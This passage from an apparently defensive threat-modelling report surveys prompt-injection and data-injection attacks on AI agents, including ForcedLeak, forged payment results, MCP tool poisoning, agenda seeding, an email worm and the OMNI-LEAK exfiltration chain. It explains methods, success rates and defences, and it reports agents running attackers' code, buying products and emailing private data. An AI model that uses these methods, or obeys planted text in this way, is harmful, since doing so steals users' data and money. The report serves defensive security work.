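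They then sent a harmless piece of JavaScript in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran the code on its server. The check that should have recognised the dangerous action beforehand failed, and Manus warned the user only after the code had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works, though the coverage does not explain what changed.

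The agent ran the code while it was still working out what the email contained. If an agent can run code, open links or unpack files while it reads, those actions are sinks too, and a team that treats reading as safe and checks only sending and paying would miss them. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* gives another laboratory example, in which a friendly-looking email led a browser agent to run JavaScript and ended in account takeovers.

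### What attackers have sent so far

EchoLeak and the Manus finding came from researchers, but on 7 October 2026 Barracuda, an email security company, published an analysis of a real campaign. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the emails targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The sample email had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, so it looked like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

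The email carried a password-protected attachment aimed at the human, with the password in the body. Security scanners often cannot open such files, but a person can, and so could an agent with an unpacking tool. The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. There was no single flaw to patch. Barracuda recommended removing hidden text before a model reads the email, checking the model's output, and having a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. An unsupervised system has no person to give that approval.

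Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that told a summariser to list changing the supplier's payment details as an urgent task. In an ordinary office, an employee would have to believe the summary and act on it for the attack to work, but at the retailer the summary would go to the router, which can order payments.

There is little evidence of actual harm. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the coverage does not mention any assistant that followed the instruction. In July 2025, Xu and a Google spokesperson told IT Brew that they had not yet seen active attacks using one such hidden-text technique. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent that September, with hidden instructions for an AI scanner to classify it as benign. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques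 par injection de prompt transmises par email* still reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

Much of the hidden text in real phishing emails contains no instructions. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises a Barracuda finding about emails padded with harmless text to get past filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes emails that concealed a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel. The researcher who found them had not seen the trick succeed. Counting emails with hidden text would therefore greatly overstate the number of attempts to take over an agent.

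### The email worm

Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an injection could spread between email assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a version of this for *Here Comes the AI Worm*, first released in 2024. Their test assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when drafting a reply. Text in the malicious email made the model copy both private data and the text itself into its reply. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply, and the text could spread again when the assistant next retrieved it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers ran it in a laboratory on models that are several generations old.

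For the worm to spread, the assistant had to retrieve the malicious email for an unrelated reply, the model had to follow the instruction and copy the text accurately, and the recipient had to use an assistant with the same weakness. A worm also grows only if each compromised mailbox compromises more than one other on average. If an assistant sends 10 infected replies and each has a 5% chance of taking over the recipient's assistant, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak soon dies out. At 200 replies the average is 10, so a busy customer service mailbox would spread a worm much more effectively than a private one.

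AI worms remain rare in the published record. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveyed 36 incidents, including demonstrations, and classed three as worms. One of the three spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories rather than email.

### ForcedLeak and text from web forms

A web form is like email in that the sender submits text and may get no reply. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers a form called Web-to-Lead that companies put on their websites. Each submission becomes a sales lead in the company's database. AI agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform can answer employees' questions about those leads.

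Noma Security found that an outsider could attack Agentforce through the form, and reported the flaw, called ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity score as 9.4. The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field, which accepts up to about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The instructions took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. According to Information Security Buzz, the agent followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, and collected customer data.

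Noma got the data out through a domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses although its registration had expired. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, quotes Noma's account of the weaknesses: poor validation of the context, a model that complied too readily, and the gap in the CSP. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses.

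A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This blocks the route Noma used to extract data, but agents can still read instructions in a form field. If an agent could also change records, an attacker might do damage without sending any data out.

The retailer's checkout form works the same way, because the records agent later reads the delivery instructions. A 200-character limit would block long payloads, but the Gemini attack fitted in a subject line. Because of the delay, anyone investigating a strange record change may have to look back weeks to find the text that caused it.

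### What an attacker learns from replies

An attacker who gets no reply has to guess the agent's instructions, its tools and why an attempt failed. In chat, each reply helps them write the next message. They can ask what the agent needs before it gives a refund, try a request slightly outside the rules and note how the agent refuses. An anonymous visitor can then close the window and use what they learned in a clean conversation.

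Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public challenge inviting people to email a test agent and make it reveal a secret. The agent used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and the model Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against following instructions in emails. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and none had succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, this result would put that chance below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

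However, the attempts were not independent or equally good, and the agent did not answer every email. Irarrázaval says in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that most attempts were one-off tries. He thinks an attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, because "Each reply is information." His challenge did not test this, and he says he would have the agent reply to everyone if he ran it again.

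Attackers did better in other tests of OpenClaw. In *BrokenClaw Part 7*, veganmosfet (2026) reports reliably getting an agent with the newer Opus 4.8 to run an attacker's code when the agent was asked to summarise an email. Varonis Threat Labs used ordinary phishing to obtain passwords and customer data from agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Stricter instructions did not fully prevent the leaks, according to Grid the Grey's *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics*. The tests used different models, settings and goals, so the results do not show which model is safest. They do suggest that thousands of failed attempts by a crowd are weak evidence about whether one skilled, persistent attacker would succeed.

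Email becomes interactive once an agent answers it. The retailer's email agent replies when the router instructs it to, so an attacker can probe it in much the same way as the chat agent, only more slowly. A refund that arrives in the attacker's account also provides feedback. The channel table should record whether the sender can see any effect of the message.

### A constructed scenario: the forged payment result

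The security company Akamai published a detailed example of what an attacker might do with such knowledge. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) invents a travel company whose main agent, Varda, talks to customers and directs other agents and tools. Nobody carried out this attack on a real company, and the scenario includes no success rate.

Varda searches for flights, takes payment and then books the ticket. Its instructions forbid it to book unless the conversation records a successful payment. The attacker wants a ticket without paying. They ask about procedures and watch how Varda refuses requests to work out this rule, the tools' names and what a payment result looks like. The booking tool needs a transaction number, which normally comes from the payment tool.

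The attacker then types a message that imitates a payment result. Varda looks through its context for a payment, finds the attacker's message and treats it as an earlier tool output. This works because, as described at the start of this report, a model cannot reliably tell where a piece of text came from. Forged fields can also reach an agent through content it fetches, without any conversation.

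How well this would work depends on the software around the model. Most chat systems label each message with its source, and developers train models to take account of the labels. The forgery would then arrive in a message labelled as the customer's, and the model might reject it. The attack is much easier if the customer's browser stores the conversation and sends it back to the server with each new message. The attacker could then edit the history and add a fake payment result with the same label as a real one.

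Amit recommends that the booking tool look up the transaction number in the payment database, where the forged one would not exist. This defence does not depend on the model detecting the forgery. A tool that only checks whether the field contains a number would issue the ticket. At the retailer, a customer might claim in chat that a colleague has already approved a refund. If no system holds a record of such approvals, nothing can check the claim, and the decision depends on how the chat agent words its report to the router.

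### Why a verified sender does not make the content safe

Email authentication checks whether a message came from a server that the domain's owner has authorised. This stops some forgeries, but an attacker can register their own domain, set it up correctly and pass the check. The EchoLeak attack worked with an email from any sender.

An attacker can also take over a genuine account. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test that began with one employee's compromised account. The testers used Copilot to study the company and write a convincing email to the chief executive, then took over the chief executive's account. They found a pending transfer of $247,500 and asked the finance team to change the bank details. Chadha points out in *Your email knows where your money is* that the request came from the chief executive's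 real mailbox, referred to a real transaction and matched the executive's usual tone. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, security systems missed the attack because every email came from an authenticated account.

Even an honest sender can deliver a payload. A customer who gets a suspicious message that claims to be from the retailer may forward it to the customer service mailbox to ask whether it is real. The email agent then reads the attacker's text, even though the customer's identity is genuine. In chat, a logged-in customer may paste in text from a website, or the customer may be the attacker.

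Verification still helps decide what a request may affect. For example, the chat agent can limit a logged-in customer to their own orders. Verification also helps investigators trace an attack to an account. But a verified sender's text should go through the same checks as a stranger's.

### Questions to ask about each channel

The six questions in the channel table apply to every source. Email, chat and web forms need more questions, which the team can answer by reading saved contexts and sending a few test messages. The answers below are for the invented retailer.

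| Channel | Question | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Which parts of a message reach the model? | Subject, body, quoted thread and attachments, including hidden text |
| Email | What private data can be in the context at the same time? | Other customers' messages, if the agent searches the mailbox |
| Email | Can the agent run code, open links or unpack files while reading? | It can unpack files |
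| Email | Can the sender see any effect? | Yes, most senders get a reply |
| Chat | What can a visitor do without logging in? | Ask about anything except an order |
| Chat | Do answers and refusals reveal rules or tool names? | The agent explains the refund rules when asked |
| Chat | Where does the software keep the conversation history? | On the server |
| Chat | Which of the customer's claims does another system check? | Payments and orders, but not approvals by staff |
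| Web form | How much text does each field accept? | 200 characters for delivery instructions |
| Web form | Which agent reads the field later, and what can it do? | The records agent, which can change customer records |

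## Text that agents fetch from web pages and tools

The retailer's web research agent has no mailbox or chat window, so an attacker has to put text on a page that the agent will find while researching. The attacker can't choose when the agent reads it and usually gets no reply, but one planted page can reach many companies' agents.

### Getting found

A search is unlikely to return malicious text unless the attacker tailors the text to it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested searches by meaning, the kind that Copilot ran in the EchoLeak attack, using ordinary questions and 11 standard document collections, one of which holds 8.8 million documents. Malicious text written without regard to the search never came up. When the researchers added a short prefix, computed to bring the text closer to one particular question, the search returned it almost every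 time. The prefix cost as little as $0.21 per question. The attacker has to guess the question and needs access to the model that the system uses to compare meanings.

In one test, a single poisoned email led GPT-4o in a multi-agent system to send out a computer's login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the search step does not depend on it.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, had more success with simpler methods. They wrote four kinds of page for each of 300 scientific questions and added them to a collection of about 5,000 abstracts. In a keyword search, the crafted page reached the top ten in 94% of cases. A filter that scored pages before the model read them cut this to 16%, though they did not adapt the pages to get past it. A page on the open web would face far more competition than in this small collection.

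Zhou and colleagues then gave 104 of these cases to two small models and could not confirm any case in which either model carried out a planted instruction. A page can therefore be very good at getting into an agent's context and still fail to make the agent follow its instructions.

### A research task from query to summary

Suppose the router asks the web research agent to recommend a new supplier of cardboard boxes. The agent writes search queries, chooses some of the results and fetches the pages. Its software turns each page into text, and the agent sends a summary to the router. An attacker who wants the retailer to buy from a bogus supplier can interfere at every step.

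The attacker can't see the agent's first queries, which may differ from one run to the next. Later queries are easier to influence, because the agent chooses them based on what it has already read. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this, called agenda seeding. The planted text introduces a made-up measure of quality, without giving any instructions, and the agent starts comparing products on it. For the boxes, this could be a durability score. When the agent searches for that score, it will mostly find pages written by the attacker who invented it.

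Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 simulated research tasks. Agenda seeding made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. With the same budget, prompt injection and generative engine optimisation (writing pages so that AI search tools will favour them) had almost no effect.

*FORGE* (2026) traces how far planted claims travel inside gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent. After a single document was added, the share of material containing planted content fell only slightly between stages, from 23.7% of the documents the agent retrieved to 21.7% of the questions it set itself and 19.5% of the notes from which it wrote its report.

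Attackers can also exploit search results. A search engine determines which pages the agent sees and usually supplies a short extract from each. Attackers can try to get their own page to rank well, or add a comment to a page that already does. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) covers 176 questions in 11 topics. For three open research systems, 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same few pages came up repeatedly. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

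Zhang and colleagues then simulated adding as few as 13 words to the extract from one such page. The page came up in 57% to 76% of runs on a topic, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports named what the attacker was promoting. Their abstract could be misread as applying the second range to all reports. Multiplying the two ranges gives roughly 22% to 39% as the share of all runs in which the report named it.

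An agent that opens the whole page reads the attacker's text alongside everything else on it, but this helped less than one might expect. In another simulation, researchers added text to discussions across an entire Reddit forum, making up at most 4% of each discussion. Of the reports that drew on one of these discussions, 30% to 53% named the attacker's choice. After news coverage of the work, a forum about medical supplements recognised that it was a target of such posts and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues tested 460 questions adapted from forums of this kind and found that altering one page put a fake compound in the recommendations 10% of the time.

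Next, the agent's software converts the page's HTML, the code behind what a browser displays, into something the model can read. This conversion determines whether the model receives instructions planted in parts of the code that visitors don't see. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70% of planted instructions were in such parts, including comments and metadata.

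The format of the text also affects how often models follow planted instructions. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models followed up to 8% of them in plain text, and that models followed fewer when the format preserved the page's structure. A plain-text converter may remove the clue that a line came from a hidden comment. The retailer's team can check this by comparing the converter's output with the page in a browser, as it did with emails.

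Last, the agent decides which claims to include in its summary. According to Luo and colleagues, most systems let the model judge which sources are credible. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a fictitious restaurant appears next to real ones, with a citation to a real Reddit page. Similarly, the retailer's router would receive the name of a box supplier in the research agent's own words. Even if the router checked the link, it would find a real discussion in which someone recommended that supplier.

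Nearly all of these figures come from simulations on open-source systems. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that had tested a complete poisoning attack on a commercial product. Zhang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's or Google's research tools without putting false content on the live web. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports pointed to pages with user-written content, so attackers have an opportunity to plant false content in its sources too.

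### What people have planted on the public web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of prompt injections that people had placed on web pages. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The team first searched for well-known injection phrases, but most matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Gemini therefore judged each passage's purpose and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

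The study found these kinds of injection:

- pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone
- guidance for AI summaries, such as a request to add context for readers
- attempts to make assistants promote a business, including one that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- a small number of attempts to steal data
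- commands to delete the files on a user's computer

Google thought the file-deletion commands were unlikely to work. Most of the authors seemed to be individual site owners playing pranks or running experiments, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also a short period, so I would not base a forecast on this figure, but it is at least evidence that people are attempting these attacks.

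The scan also has limited coverage, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and the search could only find wording close to its list of phrases. It would also miss agenda seeding and the 13-word recommendations, because they contain no instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues searched more widely, covering 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. An agent that opened pages at random would rarely encounter one, but the retailer's agent opens pages that rank well for the products the retailer sells, so its risk depends mostly on whether anyone has targeted those products.

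### Three kinds of tool output

Tools return more than web pages. For a threat model, it helps to sort their output by who could have written it.

| Kind | Examples at the retailer | Who may have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Web pages, search extracts, product reviews | Anyone who can publish or post |
| Internal records with fields that outsiders filled in | Complaints, delivery instructions, payment references | The retailer's software for some fields, customers for others |
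| The tool's own text | Its description, schema and error messages | Whoever runs the tool, sometimes quoting other people |

A schema lists the values that a tool accepts, often with a sentence explaining each one.

Internal records can contain text that customers wrote, but teams tend to trust them because they come from the company's own database. Suppose a customer complains to a retailer's chat agent about a late parcel and claims that a manager approved a $200 refund. The chat agent saves the complaint in the customer's record. Three weeks later, the customer asks for a change of address, and the records agent fetches the record. The database works as intended and returns what was saved, so the records agent reads the refund claim too.

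The same record also contains facts that the customer could not have written, such as the order number and the date of the complaint. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns trust to each field separately. In an email, it counts the sender and message ID as trusted, because the mail service supplies them, and the subject and body as untrusted. This places slightly too much trust in the sender field, which attackers can also forge. But the general approach is sound, because a single "trusted" or "untrusted" label for the whole customer database would be wrong for some fields in each record.

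Error messages need some care because an agent receives one when its plan has just failed and it has to decide what to do instead. The agent needs advice on how to fix the problem, so it will probably take any such advice in the message seriously. An outside company that runs a tool can write whatever it likes in that tool's error messages.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool's provider runs a server, and a client within the AI application requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema, and the client puts them into the model's context. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) explains that the model can't see a tool's code and chooses between tools based only on their descriptions. If the provider has put an instruction in a description,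 the model reads it before anyone has used the tool.

A poisoned tool may cause harm without ever running. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote tool descriptions that made agents misuse other tools, for instance by changing the recipient whenever they sent an email. A log would contain only what looked like normal use of a trusted email tool. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025) groups tool poisoning with the "rug pulls" described earlier and with shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how an agent uses another tool.

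Wang and colleagues tested 20 model configurations using 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. Those models are now out of date. Instructions that older tests had placed in tool results almost never worked when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. An agent that passes a test on one of these channels may therefore still fail on the other.

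Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server and tried to make the client read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a misleading link and run a script from the internet. They graded 16 of the 28 results as safe, seven as partly successful attacks and five as unsafe. The code editor Cursor failed all four tests, and Cline, a coding assistant, failed the script test.

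The file test shows how a schema can contribute to an attack. The malicious tool supposedly added two numbers, but it had an extra text field, and the tool's description contained an instruction to fill that field with the contents of two private files. Cursor read the files and passed their contents to the tool, while the user saw only a request to add two numbers. Some other clients show all the values when they ask for approval, but the user has to scroll sideways to see them in full. Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions when they registered a tool.

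Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't really establish this, because Cursor ran on its default selection of models, most of the others ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several attacks failed when the model refused. Two clients got a "safe" grade for links because they run in a text terminal and can't produce clickable ones. Cursor and Cline ran the script after an explicit instruction to do so, which is a less serious failure than obeying a hidden description. The study also reports only one grade per combination, so it does not show how often each attack would work.

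To carry out this attack on the retailer, someone would have to run or take over a service that the developers have connected. That is much harder than posting a review, but if it succeeded, the payments agent would read the poisoned description before each payment.

### Agent data injection

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, an attack in which the attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on, without giving the agent any orders. The fact might be the author of a comment or the number that identifies a button on a web page. The agent continues its user's task but gets the wrong result because the fact is false.

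They define the attack by comparing it with ordinary injection. In a simplified form of their notation, I is the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of U. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if A were one of its instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it behaves as if A were trusted data:

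LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

This is possible because a model has to infer where each field in a record starts and ends. Software marks these boundaries with punctuation or tags. An ordinary program applies exact rules to the marks, so it treats everything inside a complaint as part of the complaint. A model may mistake similar-looking characters in the complaint for the end of one record and the start of another. Choi and colleagues found that even inexact imitations, which a normal program would treat as plain text, were often enough to mislead the model.

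They demonstrated three attacks on real products:

1. The web agents Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser give the model a numbered list of the buttons and text on a page. The researchers wrote a product review that imitated an entry in this list and reused the number of the "Buy Now" button. An agent that was trying to load more reviews bought the product.
2. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can read public discussions of software bugs. A user asked for the fix that one of the project's maintainers had suggested. A stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment, by a maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command.
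3. The same three coding agents can review a proposed code change and accept it into a project. The researchers put a fake record of a completed inspection in the description of a malicious change. The agent concluded that it had already looked at the code, and accepted the change.

The first attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

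Most of these products ask the user before they act, but this was little help. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element without saying which one. The coding agents gave reasons that sounded sensible because the agents treated the forged fact as true. To catch the attack, the user would have had to check the original comment or code, which is the work they had given to the agent.

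Choi and colleagues also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside these products. The forgery succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts with records in JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% with lists of web page elements. They then added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2, with various defences:

| Defence | Share of data attacks that succeeded |
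|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan that the agent makes before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, that reads the outside data | 25.0% |
| Tracking of where data came from, normal version | 23.1% |
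| Rules on which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% |
| Tracking of where data came from, strict version | 0% |

Ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in the same systems, and only 0.2% with no added defence. The 935 injections came from an existing set, and an attacker who adapted to GPT-5.2 might succeed much more often, so these rates don't mean that the model is nearly immune to such injections.

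The filter caught 326 of the 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 data attacks. The data attacks contained no instruction for it to detect, and a forged author's name looks like any other. The second model checked whether the agent was doing what the user had asked. Because the agent was, the model allowed 94 of the data attacks. It flagged the other 14, but gave the right reason for only one of them. Planning in advance does not help much either, because the agent can follow a good plan and still pay the wrong person.

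A separate model without tools can't take harmful actions itself, but it can misread a record and pass the wrong value to the model that has tools. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The normal version of tracking let some attacks through, partly because a bug dropped the labels on some data. With random tags, the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks. The attacks that got past the tags mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history, which the agent then included in the total.

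The attacker needs to know how the agent's software formats its data. With open-source or locally installed products, they can find out by inspecting the program. Some formats exist only on a company's servers, but Choi told The Hacker News that his team had got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal them, with varying amounts of effort. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack works. In July, Choi had not heard of any fix, and there was no public report of anyone using the attack outside of tests. The tests used models from 2025, so success rates may differ on newer ones.

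The forged payment result in Akamai's travel scenario relies on the same confusion. At the retailer, a customer could write a complaint that includes what looks like a separate staff note approving a refund. The records agent might then report to the router that the refund was approved, and the router would order the payments agent to pay it. A filter for instructions would find none in the complaint, and no agent could check whether the note was real, as with approvals that a customer claims in chat.

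## How a payload passes between agents in messages

Outsiders can't write directly to the retailer's router or payments agent, so an attacker who wants a payment needs the other agents to pass the payload along. Those agents usually write their messages in their own words. The router may receive an exact copy of the attacker's text, a summary of it, or a short false statement.

### What the receiving agent reads

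Suppose a stranger emails the retailer, posing as its packaging supplier. The email mentions an unpaid invoice and gives a new bank account. The email agent has instructions to report what each message is about and what needs doing, so it reports that the supplier has changed banks and that $4,800 needs to be paid into the new account. The software adds this report to the router's context the same way it adds a tool output, although another model wrote the report after reading the stranger's email.

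The email agent has followed its instructions and summarised the email accurately. But the router has less information than the email agent had, because the report doesn't show that the email came from an unfamiliar domain or that half of the text was invisible. The software labels the report as the email agent's work, and even a signature from that agent would not show that a stranger supplied the account number. The router also has good reason to act on the report, because its job is to act on what the other agents send it.

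Elad Meged of Novee Security found a similar handover in automated coding pipelines, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). He tested three vendors' coding agents on the vendors' own repositories, with the default settings. A bot read a bug report attached to a proposed code change, took some commands from it, got them approved and posted the output publicly. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. Meged thinks prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism, and that the fault lay in how the software's decisions combined. One stage approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output because that was the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he said. These were stages of one pipeline, but the same thing can happen between separate agents.

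### Four forms of transfer

A payload can pass from one agent to the next in four forms:

| Form | What the first agent passes on | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The attacker's exact words | The email agent quotes a whole email in its report |
| Paraphrase | The attacker's request, in the agent's words | The report states that a customer wants a refund sent to a different card |
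| False fact | A claim, without any request | The records agent reports that a manager approved a $200 refund |
| Request for delegation | A task for some other agent | The email agent reports that it can't change a supplier's account and asks the router to find an agent that can |

Verbatim copying preserves the payload's details, including any instruction to copy the text again. It also gives a defender a second chance to detect the payload, because a filter between the two agents can check the same wording that a filter on the mailbox might have caught.

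Paraphrasing removes most of what a filter could recognise, such as hidden characters, strange formatting and phrases typical of attacks. The receiver gets a few sentences of normal business prose. The summary may omit part of the payload, but an account number and an amount will probably survive because it would be useless without them.

Choi and colleagues showed with their data attacks that an instruction filter can't detect a false claim, because the claim contains no instruction. The first agent only has to accept a forged record as true and repeat it.

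A request for delegation gets around the limits on the first agent's permissions. The retailer's email agent can't make payments, so a team might give it a low priority. But it doesn't need that permission if it can get the router to treat a payment as necessary. The next example shows one attack that uses several forms in turn.

### OMNI-LEAK, from a department name to an outgoing email

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) follows one planted text through three agents. The test system answers questions about a company's staff. An orchestrator passes each question to an SQL agent, which turns it into a database query, and a notification agent sends emails. Only the orchestrator knows that the other two agents exist.

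The database has a public table and a private one, which contains employees' social security numbers. The SQL agent can read the private table only if the person asking the question has permission to see it. Otherwise, the agent can't tell that the table exists. The attacker lacks this permission but can put text in the public table's field for a department's name. Naik and colleagues don't specify how the text gets there, but one possibility they mention is a customer complaint that the company's software automatically files in a database. Complaints reach the retailer's records agent the same way.

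The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker puts a malicious text in the public table.
2. Someone with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, and the SQL agent reads the malicious text while looking for the answer.
3. The SQL agent follows the text and retrieves the social security numbers.
4. The SQL agent replies to the orchestrator with the numbers and an instruction to send them to the attacker's address. The orchestrator passes this job to the notification agent.
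5. The notification agent sends the email.

The access control worked as intended. If the attacker had asked the SQL agent for the numbers directly, no wording would have worked, because the agent had no way to get them. But the system checks who is asking the question, and the answer can contain text from someone else. When a personnel manager asks which department Mark works in, the SQL agent has the manager's access while it reads the attacker's text. Each later action is also permitted on its own, since the manager may see the numbers and the notification agent may send email. The system had no rule against emailing data from the private table to an outside address. The SQL agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler because it follows the attacker's instructions with the manager's authority.

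The fourth step is a request for delegation. The SQL agent can't send email and has no information about which agent can. It only has to include the next step in its reply, because the orchestrator selects the agent to carry it out.

### How often OMNI-LEAK succeeded

The researchers wrote ten malicious texts. Some claimed that the request could not continue until someone sent the numbers, some appealed to company policy, and others prescribed a format for the answer that included the harmful step. The last combined all three tactics. Each text had an "explicit" version, which named the private table and gave the query to read it, and an "implicit" version for an attacker who didn't know how the database was organised.

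They tested both versions with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, and repeated every combination ten times. That makes 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the expected numbers reached the attacker's address. The results give the expected number of user questions per successful attack:

E = ⌈total runs ÷ successful runs⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. These are the ranges across the three databases:

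| Model | E, explicit version | E, implicit version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| gpt-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, no successes on the others | No successes |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No successes | No successes |

An appendix gives two higher figures (13 instead of 9, and 33 instead of 17), but the separate results for each type of text match the lower ones.

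An E of 4 corresponds to a success rate of 25% to 33% per question, and an E of 20 to about 5%. Every question from a privileged user is another try, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything in between. If each question had an independent 5% chance of triggering the attack, the chance of at least one success would be 64% after 20 questions and 90% after 45.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a company of 100 people, where an attack that works once in 500 questions could succeed within five days. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day and that every question brings up the malicious text. The five test questions were likely to bring it up because they were all about departments, but most questions in a real company would not, so the attack would take longer.

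However, the figures average over all ten texts, and a real attacker would use the best one. Against gpt-4.1 with the largest database, the implicit texts had an average E of 56, while the text that combined several tactics worked in 5 of 50 runs, for an E of 10. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, but the average clearly understates the risk from an attacker who can test texts in advance.

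The attacks also caused many wrong answers to ordinary questions. On the medium database, gpt-4.1's accuracy fell from 98% without an attack to 63.4% with the explicit texts present. An employee who asked about Mark's department and got a strange reply might report it, but at the retailer the reply would go to another agent, which might not notice anything strange.

### A weak agent in front of a strong one

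In this setup, claude-sonnet-4 usually recognised the malicious text. In one run, it gave the longest genuine department name and said it had ignored another entry that looked like a malicious injection. The researchers then tested whether such a model would protect a system that also used weaker models.

With claude-sonnet-4 as the orchestrator and gpt-4.1-mini as both the SQL and notification agents, the attack succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions, which was only slightly safer than using gpt-4.1-mini throughout. With the models swapped, the attack never succeeded in four of the six combinations of database and attack version. In the other two, it succeeded about once every 84 questions and once every 250.

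Naik and colleagues attribute this to paraphrasing. When gpt-4.1-mini read the malicious text, it restated the instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so claude-sonnet-4 received what looked like a normal request, without the wording it might have recognised. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. The researchers replaced both downstream agents at once, so a less cautious notification agent may account for some of the difference.

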